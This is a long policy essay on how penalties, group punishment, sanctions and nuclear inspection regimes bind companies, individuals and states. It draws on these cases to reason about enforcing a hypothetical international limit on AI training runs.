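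The law can also enlist an outsider whose help the offender needs. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asks when to hold people such as accountants and lawyers liable for misconduct that they did not commit but could have prevented. Van Loo (2020), in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability*, finds that American law already requires large companies to police third parties in areas such as environmental and consumer protection.

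A gatekeeper is often easier to deter than the offender because it gains less. In the earlier case of country A and country B, the cloud company would earn about $280 million in rent from the training run. Even at p = 0.25, a penalty of about $1.1 billion would outweigh that, while deterring a developer that expected to gain $5 billion would take a penalty of $20 billion.

### Penalties that the punisher can't afford

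The chance of punishment, *p*, depends on the enforcer's willingness to punish as well as on detection. If a government would detect the forbidden run half the time, but would impose a ruinous fine in only one in ten of the cases it detected, *p* is 0.05 and the company's fine has to be $100 billion. A government might well hesitate to impose a fine that could eliminate thousands of jobs and bankrupt a company whose models its own army uses, and raising the fine would make it hesitate more. Beyond some point, a larger threat against a powerful group deters less because fewer people believe it.

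American prosecutors faced this problem in 2012, when the bank HSBC admitted that it had failed to stop drug cartels from laundering money through it. HSBC paid $1.9 billion and avoided a criminal trial. In 2013, Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that some banks had become too large to prosecute easily, because criminal charges could harm the economy. Imprisoning one executive costs a government far less than closing a bank. The same reasoning favours Hamilton's view of states, since sending an army against a state costs more than sending a sheriff to arrest a person.

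Companies have a smaller version of the same problem with their own staff. A company may promise to dismiss anyone who breaks the safety rules, but be reluctant to do so when the offender is its best engineer. Arlen and Kraakman argue that employees have more reason to believe the promise if the company is liable for failing to enforce its rules.

A penalty that applies only after a catastrophe is also a weak deterrent, even if the enforcer is determined. Suppose the law fines the company $20 billion only if its model causes a catastrophe, and the directors put the chance of that at one in a thousand. Even if they were certain that the company would pay, the expected fine would be only $20 million, against a gain of $5 billion. A larger fine would soon exceed what the company owns, and directors whom the catastrophe had killed or ruined would have nothing left to lose. By contrast, a $20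 billion fine for the run itself, with a one-in-four chance of conviction, is an expected fine of $5 billion, whatever the directors believe about the danger.

### When nobody knows who did it

A group penalty may deter even if the members can't police one another. In Dillbary and Miceli's model, the enforcer chooses how many people to punish, how large the penalty is, and how much to spend on investigation. The model leaves out monitoring within the group, and Dillbary and Miceli say they are explaining group punishment rather than recommending it.

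In one example, one of 200 protesters breaks a window and does $500 of damage. The police could spend heavily to identify the culprit and fine that person $500, or they could fine all 200 protesters $500 each, so that the culprit is certain to pay. If they fined 50 protesters at random, each fine would have to be $2,000, and if they fined only one, it would have to be $100,000. The culprit's expected fine is $500 in every case, so the deterrent is the same. Few protesters could pay $100,000, but fining more people lowers each fine to an amount they are more likely to be able to pay.

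The result depends on assuming that fines cost society nothing and that wrongful punishment doesn't matter. Under those assumptions, the best policy in the model is to spend nothing on finding the culprit. Prison, unlike such fines, is costly. If a day in jail costs the inmate $500 and the state $100, jailing all 200 protesters for a day costs $120,000 over a $500 window. Once punishment is costly, or wrongful punishment counts as a cost, the best policy is either to punish a single person or to impose the largest penalty allowed. In larger groups, the innocent soon outnumber the guilty. If there is a 70 per cent chance that a group of ten includes the offender, punishing all ten means punishing 9.3 innocent people on average.

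American prosecutors tried something similar after protests at President Trump's inauguration in January 2017. The police arrested more than 200 people, including journalists and medics, and prosecutors sought to hold dozens of them responsible for damage that a handful had done. The trials led to acquittals and mistrials, and by 2018 prosecutors had dropped all the remaining charges.

Dillbary and Miceli also set aside the possibility that people who expect punishment anyway have less reason to obey. They think this is unlikely for most people, but the effect could be strong in a small group of rivals. Suppose that each of ten companies can gain $10 million by breaking a rule, and that all ten must pay $15 million if any of them does. A company that expects the other nine to comply would lose $5 million by cheating. If it expects one of them to cheat, it expects to pay the $15 million anyway,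 so it would be $10 million better off by cheating too.

*Evolution of public cooperation in a monitored society with implicated punishment* (2015) reaches the same conclusion with a mathematical model. Punishing the whole group makes people want to comply if the others do and cheat if they don't. A group penalty can therefore speed up the spread of default that Hamilton feared. Charging the group $15 million for each violation, instead of once, would remove the incentive to cheat when others do, but the enforcer would have to count the violations.

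### Experiments on group punishment

Chapkovski tested whether group penalties make people police one another, in a laboratory experiment published in *PLOS ONE*. Participants played 15 rounds in anonymous groups of three. In each round they received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a group project. Every token contributed paid half a token to each member, so contributing helped the group but cost the contributor half a token.

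A computer then checked each group with a probability of one in three. In one version, any member who had contributed ten tokens or fewer lost seven tokens. In the other, all three members lost seven tokens if any one of them had contributed too little. Some groups could also punish their own members, at a cost of one token for every two they took away.

The official fine was too small to deter a selfish player, who saved 5.5 tokens by contributing nothing instead of 11 and faced an expected fine of only 2.3. Another member could have made this unprofitable by spending two tokens on punishment. Under the group penalty, each of the other members also stood to lose an expected 2.3 tokens per round because of the free-rider, so they had more reason to punish. But Chapkovski found no evidence that collective sanctions increase cooperation.

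This was a hard test for Levinson's argument. The participants were strangers who had no loyalty to one another and could not dismiss anybody. Levinson also relies heavily on members knowing one another better than the enforcer does, but here the computer identified free-riders at no cost, so the enforcer did not need the members' knowledge.

Other experiments suggest that it matters who imposes the penalty. Chapkovski describes an unpublished experiment by Dickson in which one member of each group of five could punish the other four collectively. If the punisher gained from the group's success, collective punishment raised cooperation slightly and briefly. If the punisher's interests were opposed to the group's, it reduced cooperation. Duell (2023), in *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation*, let players commit to punishing everyone if the group fell short of a target.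 They could see the group's total output but had only unreliable information about each person's contribution. Cooperation was higher when players could make this commitment. Similarly, countries might accept a group penalty they had agreed to in a treaty but resist one that a rival imposed.

### The innocent members

A group penalty may be unjust even if it works. Liptak describes how the Pakistani army threatened to demolish houses in a town near the Afghan border unless tribal elders handed over 72 men who had allegedly sheltered al-Qaeda members. The law professor George Fletcher accepted that tribes might have a duty to help the government, but denied that this duty entitled the army to threaten mass destruction or that collective guilt justifies collective punishment.

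Levinson doubts that the people who bear such punishments are always "truly innocent", because someone who could have prevented or reported a crime but did nothing may be nearly as responsible as the criminal. But this argument covers only those who knew about the crime and could have acted, which excludes a child in one of the demolished houses or an AI company's receptionist who loses her job after a fine. The argument also seems to justify penalising the negligent members individually rather than the whole group.

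Another reply is that some acts belong to a group and not to any single member. For example, a company's directors might approve a training run only because they vote on each safety check separately. *In Defense of Corporate Criminal Liability* (2000) argues that companies have identities distinct from those of their owners, managers and employees, and that a community can therefore condemn them as it condemns individuals. *From Moral Agency to Collective* concedes that groups can't act or intend as people do, but argues that only one notion of moral responsibility, a Kantian one, requires that ability.

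Neither argument settles who should bear the penalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* distinguishes whether a group can be blameworthy from how to divide the blame among its members. A company may be guilty of an illegal run without its receptionist deserving any part of the penalty. Courts can sometimes avoid this problem by ordering the company to change how it makes decisions, such as by requiring the directors to vote on the run as a whole. Such an order corrects the fault without harming the receptionist, but it may be too mild to deter a company that expects to gain $5 billion.

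The objection is weaker for companies than for countries. Shareholders choose to invest and usually can't lose more than they put in, and employees can look for other work. Most people can't easily leave a country whose government breaks a treaty, and many had no say in choosing that government.

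## What have sanctions on countries and on named persons achieved?

### Iraq in the 1990s

Four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United Nations (UN) Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq. Restrictions on trade or finance with a whole country are called *comprehensive sanctions*. The ban hurt ordinary Iraqis, who had no say in Saddam Hussein's decision to invade. Iraq had been importing about 70 per cent of its food (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017, *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*), and its government quickly introduced rationing.

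Economists tended to expect that the cost of the 1990 sanctions would drive Iraq's army out of Kuwait within a year. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) recall in *Economic Sanctions* that many political scientists doubted it, because a leader who has gone to war already thinks the stakes justify heavy losses. The question was never settled, because an American-led coalition attacked after little more than five months and expelled the Iraqi army.

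The Security Council then said it would keep the sanctions in place until Iraq gave up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Iraq gave up more than its enemies believed. Inspectors concluded after the American invasion of 2003 that it had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. It also recognised its border with Kuwait in 1994. But it hid its biological weapons programme until 1995 and kept UN inspectors out from 1998 to 2002, and Saddam stayed in power until the invasion. The sanctions probably deserve some credit for the disarmament, along with the inspections and the lost war. Hamilton had worried that a state could disguise its failure to comply. In Iraq's case, other governments could not recognise compliance either, because Iraq destroyed weapons in secret and kept poor records of it.

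The sanctions and the war together impoverished Iraq. Income per head fell from about $3,500 to under $700, according to MERIP's *The Public Health Impact of Sanctions* (2000). The number of children who died is less certain. In 1999 Unicef, the UN children's agency, surveyed 24,000 households in the area Saddam controlled. The results suggested that deaths before age five had risen from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. Unicef's director said 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s.

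Saddam's government had supplied the interviewers for the 1999 survey. Surveys in 2004, 2006 and 2011 asked women about births in the same years, and all three put the child death rate for 1995 to 2000 at around 40 per 1,000. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that the government rigged the 1999 survey to get the sanctions lifted. The campaign group GICJ rejects their conclusion in *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*. The later surveys are more persuasive because they agree with one another and Saddam's officials were not involved in them. They may still miss some deaths, since older women tend to under-report children who died long ago. The organisers of the 2004 survey suspected this and interviewed every household again, but the rate was still low.

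Even on the lower figures, the sanctions put pressure on people who could do little to influence the government, since Iraqis who opposed Saddam risked their lives. Rationing also made families depend on his government for food. *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997) argues that even unpopular rulers can often protect their supporters by shifting the burden of sanctions onto opponents and people without political rights.

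### From whole countries to named targets

The Security Council last imposed new comprehensive sanctions in 1994, and it lifted those on Iraq in 2003. Since then it has relied on *targeted sanctions*, which are asset freezes, travel bans or trade bans on named persons, firms or goods. *UN sanctions and peace negotiations* (Biersteker, 2015) attributes the change to the humanitarian harm in Iraq. Individual governments have also moved away from comprehensive sanctions. According to Felbermayr and colleagues, complete trade bans affected 3 per cent of all pairs of countries in the early 1990s but have affected less than 0.1 per cent since 2003.

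Many targeted sanctions still affect whole groups of people. Of the UN's targeted measures between 1991 and 2014, 87 per cent included an arms embargo and 73 per cent included sanctions on individuals. An arms embargo weakens a whole army, and a ban on a country's oil exports can impoverish people who have no role in its government. Biersteker reports humanitarian harm in 39 per cent of the UN's targeted sanctions episodes and an increase in corruption and crime in 69 per cent.

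Banks can also broaden the effects of sanctions on named people, because a bank that can't tell whether a payment will benefit someone on the list may refuse all business with that person's country. United Nations University's *UN Targeted Sanctions* (2017) describes this as a growing practice, which spreads the effects to a much wider population, particularly in countries in civil war.

### What the success rates measure

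The best-known study of sanctions is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), which covers 204 episodes from the First World War to 2000. It scores each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the government imposing the sanctions got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. The two scores are multiplied, and a result of 9 or more counts as a success. A partly achieved goal to which sanctions made a modest contribution (3 × 3 = 9) therefore counts as a success, while a fully achieved goal in which they played a minor part (4 × 2 = 8) does not.

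By this standard, 34 per cent of the episodes succeeded. The rate was 51 per cent for modest goals, such as the release of a political prisoner, and 31 per cent for attempts to change a regime or weaken a country's armed forces. Sanctions succeeded more often against democracies (47 per cent) than autocracies (28 per cent), and against friends (46 per cent) than adversaries (19 per cent).

Pape re-examined the study's second edition, which claimed 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only five of those successes. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demands after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and no other explanation for the concession was more credible. In his view, force had decided 18 of the 40 cases. The Indian army, for example, had conquered the princely state of Hyderabad in four days in 1948. In eight cases the target had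 conceded nothing that mattered, six were not economic sanctions, and three were impossible to judge. Kimberly Ann Elliott, a co-author of the original study, disputed the recount, and Pape defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

Much of the disagreement about whether sanctions work is over which question to ask. Hufbauer and his colleagues ask whether sanctions contribute to an outcome, and they warn governments not to rely on sanctions alone. Pape asks whether sanctions can achieve a political goal without force. His question matters more for enforcing an AI treaty against a nuclear-armed state, because other states could hardly threaten to invade it.

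The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than fifty scholars and officials, studied the UN's targeted sanctions separately. It divided 23 country programmes into 63 episodes, starting a new one whenever the measures or their main purpose changed. It also distinguished between *coercing* a target to change its behaviour, *constraining* it by making a forbidden activity harder, and *signalling* that it has broken an international norm. Biersteker and van Bergeijk give the resulting rates in *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*

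| Study | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 204 episodes, 1914–2000 | Sanctions helped to achieve at least part of the goal | 34% |
| Pape | 115 cases, 1914–1990 | The target conceded, and nothing else explains it better | 4% |
| Consortium: coercing | 63 UN episodes, 1991–2013 | The target changed its behaviour | 10% |
| Consortium: constraining | The same episodes | The target found the activity harder or costlier | 27% |
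| Consortium: signalling | The same episodes | The measures conveyed or reinforced a norm | 27% |

A newer collection, the Global Sanctions Database, holds 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. The New York Times (2022), using an earlier version, reported that sanctions had completely achieved 35 per cent of their objectives. Two of the researchers cautioned that such judgments are partly subjective.

### Why the rates cannot simply be compared

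The table doesn't show that sanctions on countries work three times as well as sanctions on named targets, because the demands differed in difficulty. The 34 per cent includes demands that a government could meet with little sacrifice, whereas about 60 per cent of the consortium's episodes concern armed conflict. A rebel commander who expects to be killed if he disarms won't do so to recover a bank account.

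The UN also never uses sanctions alone. Biersteker finds diplomacy in 97 per cent of the targeted episodes, sanctions by regional organisations in 77 per cent and military force in 55 per cent. If a warlord signs a peace agreement after peacekeepers arrive and his accounts are frozen, researchers have to judge how much the freeze contributed. The consortium's success rates changed a good deal as its work went on. Its preliminary report, *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012), covered 56 episodes and put the rates at 13 per cent for coercing, 42 per cent for constraining and 43 per cent for signalling.

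Successful threats are mostly missing from the data. Suppose a government privately threatens 100 others with sanctions and 60 give way. It then imposes sanctions on the remaining 40, and eight of those give way. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions will report a success rate of 20 per cent, although 68 of the 100 governments complied. Hufbauer and colleagues include some public threats, such as one against Ecuador after a coup in 2000, but a private threat that works may leave no record. Counting all 68 as successes could also overstate the effect of sanctions, since some of the 60 might have complied without any threat.

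Recent work has not settled what makes sanctions succeed. *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions* (Demena and van Bergeijk, 2025) questions whether the statistical evidence is as compelling as researchers often claim. *International Economic Sanctions* (Iacoviello, 2025) finds that targets adapt when governments tighten sanctions gradually and enforce them weakly.

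The economic damage from sanctions also depends on how much trade they cover. The Kiel Institute's *Effectiveness of sanctions* uses data since 1920 and estimates that sanctions on trade worth 1 per cent of a country's GDP lower its GDP by only 0.3 percentage points on average over five years. To do serious damage, sanctions must cover trade worth about 10 per cent of GDP, roughly a third of an industrial country's foreign trade.

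### How a person gets onto a sanctions list, and off it

A government proposes a name for a UN sanctions list by sending it, with reasons, to a committee of diplomats, one from each of the Security Council's fifteen members. If none of them objects in time, the name goes on the list. Every UN member must then freeze the person's assets and refuse them entry, though no state has to shut out its own citizens. Banks do most of the enforcement by checking their customers against the list. The listed person can ask a government to release money for food, rent and lawyers.

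The committee doesn't hear from the person before sanctioning them, because a warning would give them time to move their money. It holds no trial and does not need proof beyond reasonable doubt. The case may rest on intelligence that the proposing government won't show to the other members or the person accused.

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, spent more than a decade fighting sanctions against him. The UN listed him in October 2001 as a suspected financier of al-Qaeda, and the European Union (EU) froze his assets. No court had convicted him, and nobody showed him the evidence. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU's freeze as it applied to him, because the EU had denied him a hearing and effective review by a court. The Court held that a UN decision did not excuse the EU from respecting fundamental rights. The EU sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons and listed him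 again. In 2013 the Court ruled for him again, because the EU had to substantiate at least one of its reasons and had produced no evidence for any of them.

By then the UN had changed its procedure. In December 2009 the Security Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who gathers information on a listing, speaks to the listed person and reports to the committee. Since 2011, a name that the Ombudsperson recommends removing comes off the list after 60 days, unless the whole committee agrees to keep it or a member refers the case to the Security Council. Dozens of people have left the list this way, including Kadi in October 2012. But the office is not a court, and governments can withhold intelligence from it. It covers only the al-Qaeda and Islamic State list, and people on the UN's other lists have a weaker procedure.

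### Russian businesspeople since 2022

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze the assets of many of Russia's richest businesspeople. Some politicians hoped these people would press President Vladimir Putin to stop. By March 2023, the governments involved had blocked more than $58 billion belonging to sanctioned Russians, according to their task force.

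A few of those listed spoke out against the war. Oleg Tinkov, the founder of a large bank, called it crazy in April 2022, and said the Kremlin then forced him to sell his stake in the bank for a fraction of its value. Britain removed him from its list in 2023. Arkady Volozh, a co-founder of the internet company Yandex, called the invasion barbaric in August 2023, and the EU removed him from its list the following March. Both men were living abroad when they spoke. Most of the others said nothing or called vaguely for peace, and the war was in its fourth year at the end of 2025.

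Putin had far more power over these people than they had over him. In 2003 the Russian authorities arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the country's richest man, and he spent ten years in prison. Under sanctions a billionaire might lose a yacht in Italy, but he could lose everything in Russia if he defied Putin. Forbes counted 117 Russian billionaires in 2021, 83 in 2022 and 140 in 2025, so those who stayed loyal could still do well. The sanctions may even have weakened any opposition within the elite, because those who broke with Putin left the country and lost whatever influence they had there.

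The effect of the sanctions on named businesspeople is hard to isolate, because the same governments also restricted Russia's banks, imports and central bank reserves. These sanctions may have had other effects, such as making it harder for the businesspeople to finance the war. But the sanctioning governments came to rely more on trying to reduce the Russian state's income. KSE, a Ukrainian research group, describes the sanctions of 2025 as focused mainly on oil and gas earnings. The EU has also immobilised €210 billion of the Russian state's assets.

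Evidence also remained a problem. In April 2024 an EU court annulled the 2022 and 2023 listings of the bankers Mikhail Fridman and Petr Aven because the EU had not adequately shown that they supported the war. Both men stayed under sanctions under later decisions that the judgment did not cover.

### Sanctions and the federalist argument

Hamilton's claim that states yield only to force fits Kuwait and, on Pape's count, many supposed successes of sanctions, but it does not fit Libya. Collective pressure on Libya brought two individuals before a court, an outcome that Hamilton's choice between courts and war does not allow for. In 1992 the UN banned flights to and from Libya, which had refused to hand over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie. Libya surrendered them in 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions. Biersteker notes that the suspension is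 credited with breaking the stalemate. Scottish judges sitting in the Netherlands then convicted one of the men and acquitted the other.

The record supports Ellsworth's objection more strongly. Comprehensive sanctions hurt the innocent along with the guilty, and in Iraq the innocent had almost no means of restraining the guilty. Sanctioning named individuals reduces this harm, but Russia's billionaires could not restrain their government either. Sanctions on a named person are more likely to work when they aim to change that person's own conduct rather than their government's.

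Even then, a sanctions list is much weaker than the courts Hamilton had in mind, which could send a sheriff to arrest anyone in the country. A list affects people only where they travel, bank or do business. In the invented AI case, country B and its allies could freeze the chief executive's foreign accounts and refuse them entry. But a chief executive who lives in A and keeps all their money there could start another training run the next day. An engineer who hopes to work abroad would have more to lose from being listed.

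Sanctions can take effect before a trial could begin. That speed is useful in an emergency, when the aim is to stop someone from paying for chips or moving a model abroad. A listing is harder to justify as a lasting penalty. Kadi spent eleven years on the UN's sanctions list, longer than many convicted criminals spend in prison, and never had a trial.

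## What does nuclear regulation show about binding states and binding operators?

Nuclear inspectors have tried since around 1960 to detect breaches in time to stop them, whereas sanctions usually start after a rule has been broken. The inspectors work under three systems that cover much the same materials but place the duty on different parties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes agreements with governments. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses companies and the people who operate their reactors. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, binds the companies in its member states directly.

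| System | Who has the duty | Who inspects | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | The state | IAEA inspectors | The IAEA's Board reports the state to the UN Security Council |
| NRC | The company and each licensed operator | NRC inspectors | A notice, a fine, loss of the licence or a ban from the industry |
| Euratom | The company | European Commission inspectors | A warning, loss of benefits, outside administration or removal of nuclear material |

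### Licences for companies and for people

A company that wants to run a reactor in the United States needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which keeps inspectors permanently at every plant. The people at the controls also need licences, which require them to pass an examination and a medical check. Both the company and the individual operators therefore have legal duties, and the NRC can penalise either.

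Inspectors grade each violation by severity. For most minor ones, the company only has to correct the problem. More serious violations lead to what the NRC calls escalated action, which means a formal notice, sometimes with a fine, or an order. The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2024 lists 73 escalated actions, including 54 notices without a fine and 14 proposed fines totalling $188,000, or about $13,400 each. None of the fines concerned a reactor. For 2025, *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists 71 actions and 12 fines totalling $203,400, again with none for a reactor licensee.

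Fourteen of the 2024 actions were against individuals. Thirteen were notices, and in the other the NRC banned a manager at a firm that X-rays industrial equipment from licensed work for three years because he had deliberately told an employee to work without a second qualified person present. In a separate case, two former employees of the company Mistras had falsified calibration certificates for equipment used at nuclear plants. Their criminal convictions came with bans of two and five years. Mistras settled with the NRC, promised improvements and paid no fine.

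These bans can also apply to the people who run a company. The NRC's *In the Matter of Mark M. Ficek* (2010) barred the president and owner of a testing firm from licensed work with immediate effect. Even if a company reimburses its managers for fines, it can't let a banned manager return to licensed work.

The fines are too small to explain why reactor owners obey. *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (PolicyRisk, 2026) puts the maximum at $372,240 per violation per day, which is modest for an electricity company. The licence to operate is worth far more. At an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $960,000 a day, so one day's closure would cost its owner five times as much as all the fines the NRC proposed in 2024. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been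 sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed shut for about two years.

The owner's dependence on the licence also encourages it to report its own mistakes. A company that finds and fixes a violation usually avoids a fine, which is close to what Arlen and Kraakman recommend for companies in general. The NRC therefore regards a high share of notices of violation without fines as a good sign.

### A forgotten pallet in Lingen

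Euratom's founding treaty of 1957 requires companies to declare their installations to the European Commission and keep records of their nuclear material. Euratom's regulations also require them to announce exports in advance. These rules have direct effect, which means they bind companies without further national law.

In 1990, the Commission used its power to take over part of a company's management. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990), workers at Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a fuel maker in the German town of Lingen, moved a pallet out of storage on 8 May to remove one box of uranium. They then left the pallet by mistake near an area for empty containers, with three boxes still inside. Three days later another employee saw the radioactivity labels, assumed that the containers were empty and replaced the labels with ones for empty containers.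 A lorry took them to Luxembourg airport with 72 empty containers, and a cargo plane flew them to Seattle. The company's American parent discovered about 147 kilograms of low-enriched uranium in a routine radiation check on 15 May, and the Lingen company told the Commission the next day.

The Commission accepted that nobody had meant to divert the uranium. It still considered the breach serious, because inspectors can't account for material that leaves the country without a record. The treaty allowed four penalties, in order of severity: a warning, the withdrawal of benefits such as financial aid, up to four months under outside administration, and the removal of nuclear material. The Commission thought a warning too mild and chose outside administration for the full four months.

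The administrators started work on 21 August. They could see any document, enter any office and give instructions to managers and staff, but only on matters connected with nuclear safeguards. Their job was to correct the company's internal rules and check that people followed them. This collective penalty avoided much of the harm to innocent members, since the company could go on making fuel and nobody had to lose a job. It also corrected the procedures that had caused the breach, whereas a fine would have left the company to correct them itself.

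The European Commission would have found a determined offender harder to deal with. The company in Lingen had reported itself, and the German government had to agree on who the administrators would be. The Commission has no police force to enter a plant if the owner and the government both refuse. It brought another case in 1992, against the operator of the Dounreay site in Scotland, but it has seldom had to penalise anyone.

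### What the IAEA can do to a state

The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international authority control of dangerous nuclear work. It failed, and governments settled for inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, every member state without nuclear weapons has to sign a *safeguards* agreement with the IAEA. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and sends them to the IAEA. Inspectors then visit its plants, weigh and measure the material, and check the seals and cameras they left on earlier visits. They deal with plant managers every day, but only the state has obligations to the IAEA.

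If the accounts don't match, the inspectors ask the state to explain. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* sets out the steps after that. The director general reports to the Board of Governors, which is made up of 35 governments. The Board may formally find the state in non-compliance, call on it to fix the problem, and report the non-compliance to all IAEA members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The Board can also withdraw technical aid. Anything stronger, such as sanctions, depends on the Security Council, where Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States each have a veto.

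The inspection schedule depends on how quickly a state could turn its material into a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the interval is normally a month. An inspector who visited a data centre monthly would have three chances to notice the 100-day training run in the invented case, but only one before the run passed the legal limit on day 50. If country B had never declared the data centre, the inspector would have no chance. Nuclear safeguards had the same weakness for decades, because inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared.

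### Five governments that hid nuclear work

| State | Secret work began | How it came to light | Board's first finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | About 1982 | Inspections after the Gulf War, 1991 | July 1991 |
| North Korea | By 1990 | IAEA samples, 1992 | April 1993 |
| Libya | Early 1980s | Intelligence and Libya's own admission, 2003 | March 2004 |
| Iran | 1985 | An exiled opposition group, 2002 | September 2005 |
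| Syria | About 2001 | An Israeli air strike, 2007 | June 2011 |

Iraq enriched uranium in secret for years while IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors. Israel had bombed one of these in 1981, before it started operating, and some historians think the bombing led Saddam Hussein to expand the secret programme. Only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere did they discover the programme's full extent and destroy the equipment.

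North Korea is the strongest example of inspectors detecting a breach and enforcement failing to stop it. It joined the NPT in 1985 but didn't let inspectors in until 1992. Within months, their samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused to let them see two suspected waste sites, and the Security Council asked it to cooperate but imposed no penalty. A deal with the United States froze plutonium production at its main site from 1994 to 2002. When the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after the test, 13 years after the IAEA's Board reported the breach.

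The Iraqi and North Korean cases exposed what NTI, an American research group, calls a loophole for undeclared facilities. In response, the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol in 1997. The protocol lets inspectors visit more places and take samples there, but it applies only to states that agree to it.

Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme without a war. Britain and the United States were already negotiating with Muammar Gaddafi's government in October 2003 when they stopped a ship taking centrifuge parts for enriching uranium to Libya. Gaddafi renounced nuclear weapons in December, and the Americans flew out the most sensitive equipment. It is difficult to tell what persuaded him, because he wanted an end to sanctions but had also just seen the United States invade Iraq.

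In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert. Syria cleared the ruins and allowed the IAEA one visit, in which inspectors found particles of uranium. The agency did not conclude until 2011 that the building had very probably been a reactor. The agency's Board reported Syria to the Security Council, which did nothing because Russia and China were opposed. The government that replaced Bashar al-Assad's in December 2024 has let inspectors visit related sites.

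Iran's case has lasted longest. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council ordered it to stop certain nuclear work and then imposed several rounds of sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). A 2015 deal suspended the sanctions and limited Iran's enrichment. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. Iran also failed to explain traces of uranium at several undeclared sites. On 12 June 2025 the Board found it in breach again, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, as MyJoyOnline reported. The UN sanctions returned the same year.

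Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in. The IAEA stopped its verification work because of the attacks (IAEA, 2025). Since then, Iran has let inspectors into the Bushehr power station but not into the bombed sites. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. That war also damaged nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

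The inspectors now know less about Iran's uranium than they did before the strikes. Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, and the IAEA has been unable to check it since June 2025, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, as roughly the amount needed for one weapon. If the whole stock is at 60 per cent, Iran has enough for

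440.9 × 0.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 weapons

if it enriches the uranium further. There is also an enrichment plant near Isfahan that inspectors were due to see for the first time on the day the bombing began. The IAEA does not know exactly where it is.

In September 2026 the IAEA Board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, so the Arms Control Association thinks the Council is unlikely to act. Iran's ambassador told the Board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". In November, Iran said it also could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 19 November 2026).

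Hamilton would have recognised Iran's claim that it is unable to comply. The claim is especially hard to judge because the bombing made some sites dangerous and also gave Iran a reason to hide whatever survived. Hamilton's prediction of war also seems to fit, since foreign air forces have bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, though none of those attacks clearly carried out a Security Council decision to punish a breach of safeguards. The one arguable exception is the American-led coalition's bombing of Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991, which was part of the campaign to free Kuwait.

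The strikes in Syria and Iran show both the appeal and the limits of force. The Syrian reactor was a single building, and Syria is not known to have built another. Iran had many sites, trained engineers and a stock of uranium that it could move. Bombing can destroy machines, but inspectors still have to be on the ground to count what is left.

### Willing companies and unwilling governments

The American record looks much better than the IAEA's. Of the 95 American reactors that the NRC assessed for 2025, 90 were in the top category for safety and security, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. But American electricity companies and states like Iraq differ in their motives and their ability to resist enforcement, so the comparison doesn't show that rules simply work better on companies than on states. An American electricity company wants to sell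 power and needs a licence to do so. It has no army, it cannot veto a penalty, and a court will enforce an NRC order against it. Iraq wanted a bomb and had no comparable reason to keep the IAEA's approval.

A fairer test compares all safeguarded states with all reactor owners. The IAEA applies safeguards in about 190 countries, and its Board has formally found six in breach: the five above and Romania, whose new government asked the agency in 1992 to investigate what the old one had done. Most governments comply, as do most reactor owners. But many of those governments never wanted nuclear weapons, so their compliance doesn't prove that inspections deter violations, just as 90 well-run reactors don't prove that the NRC's fines do.

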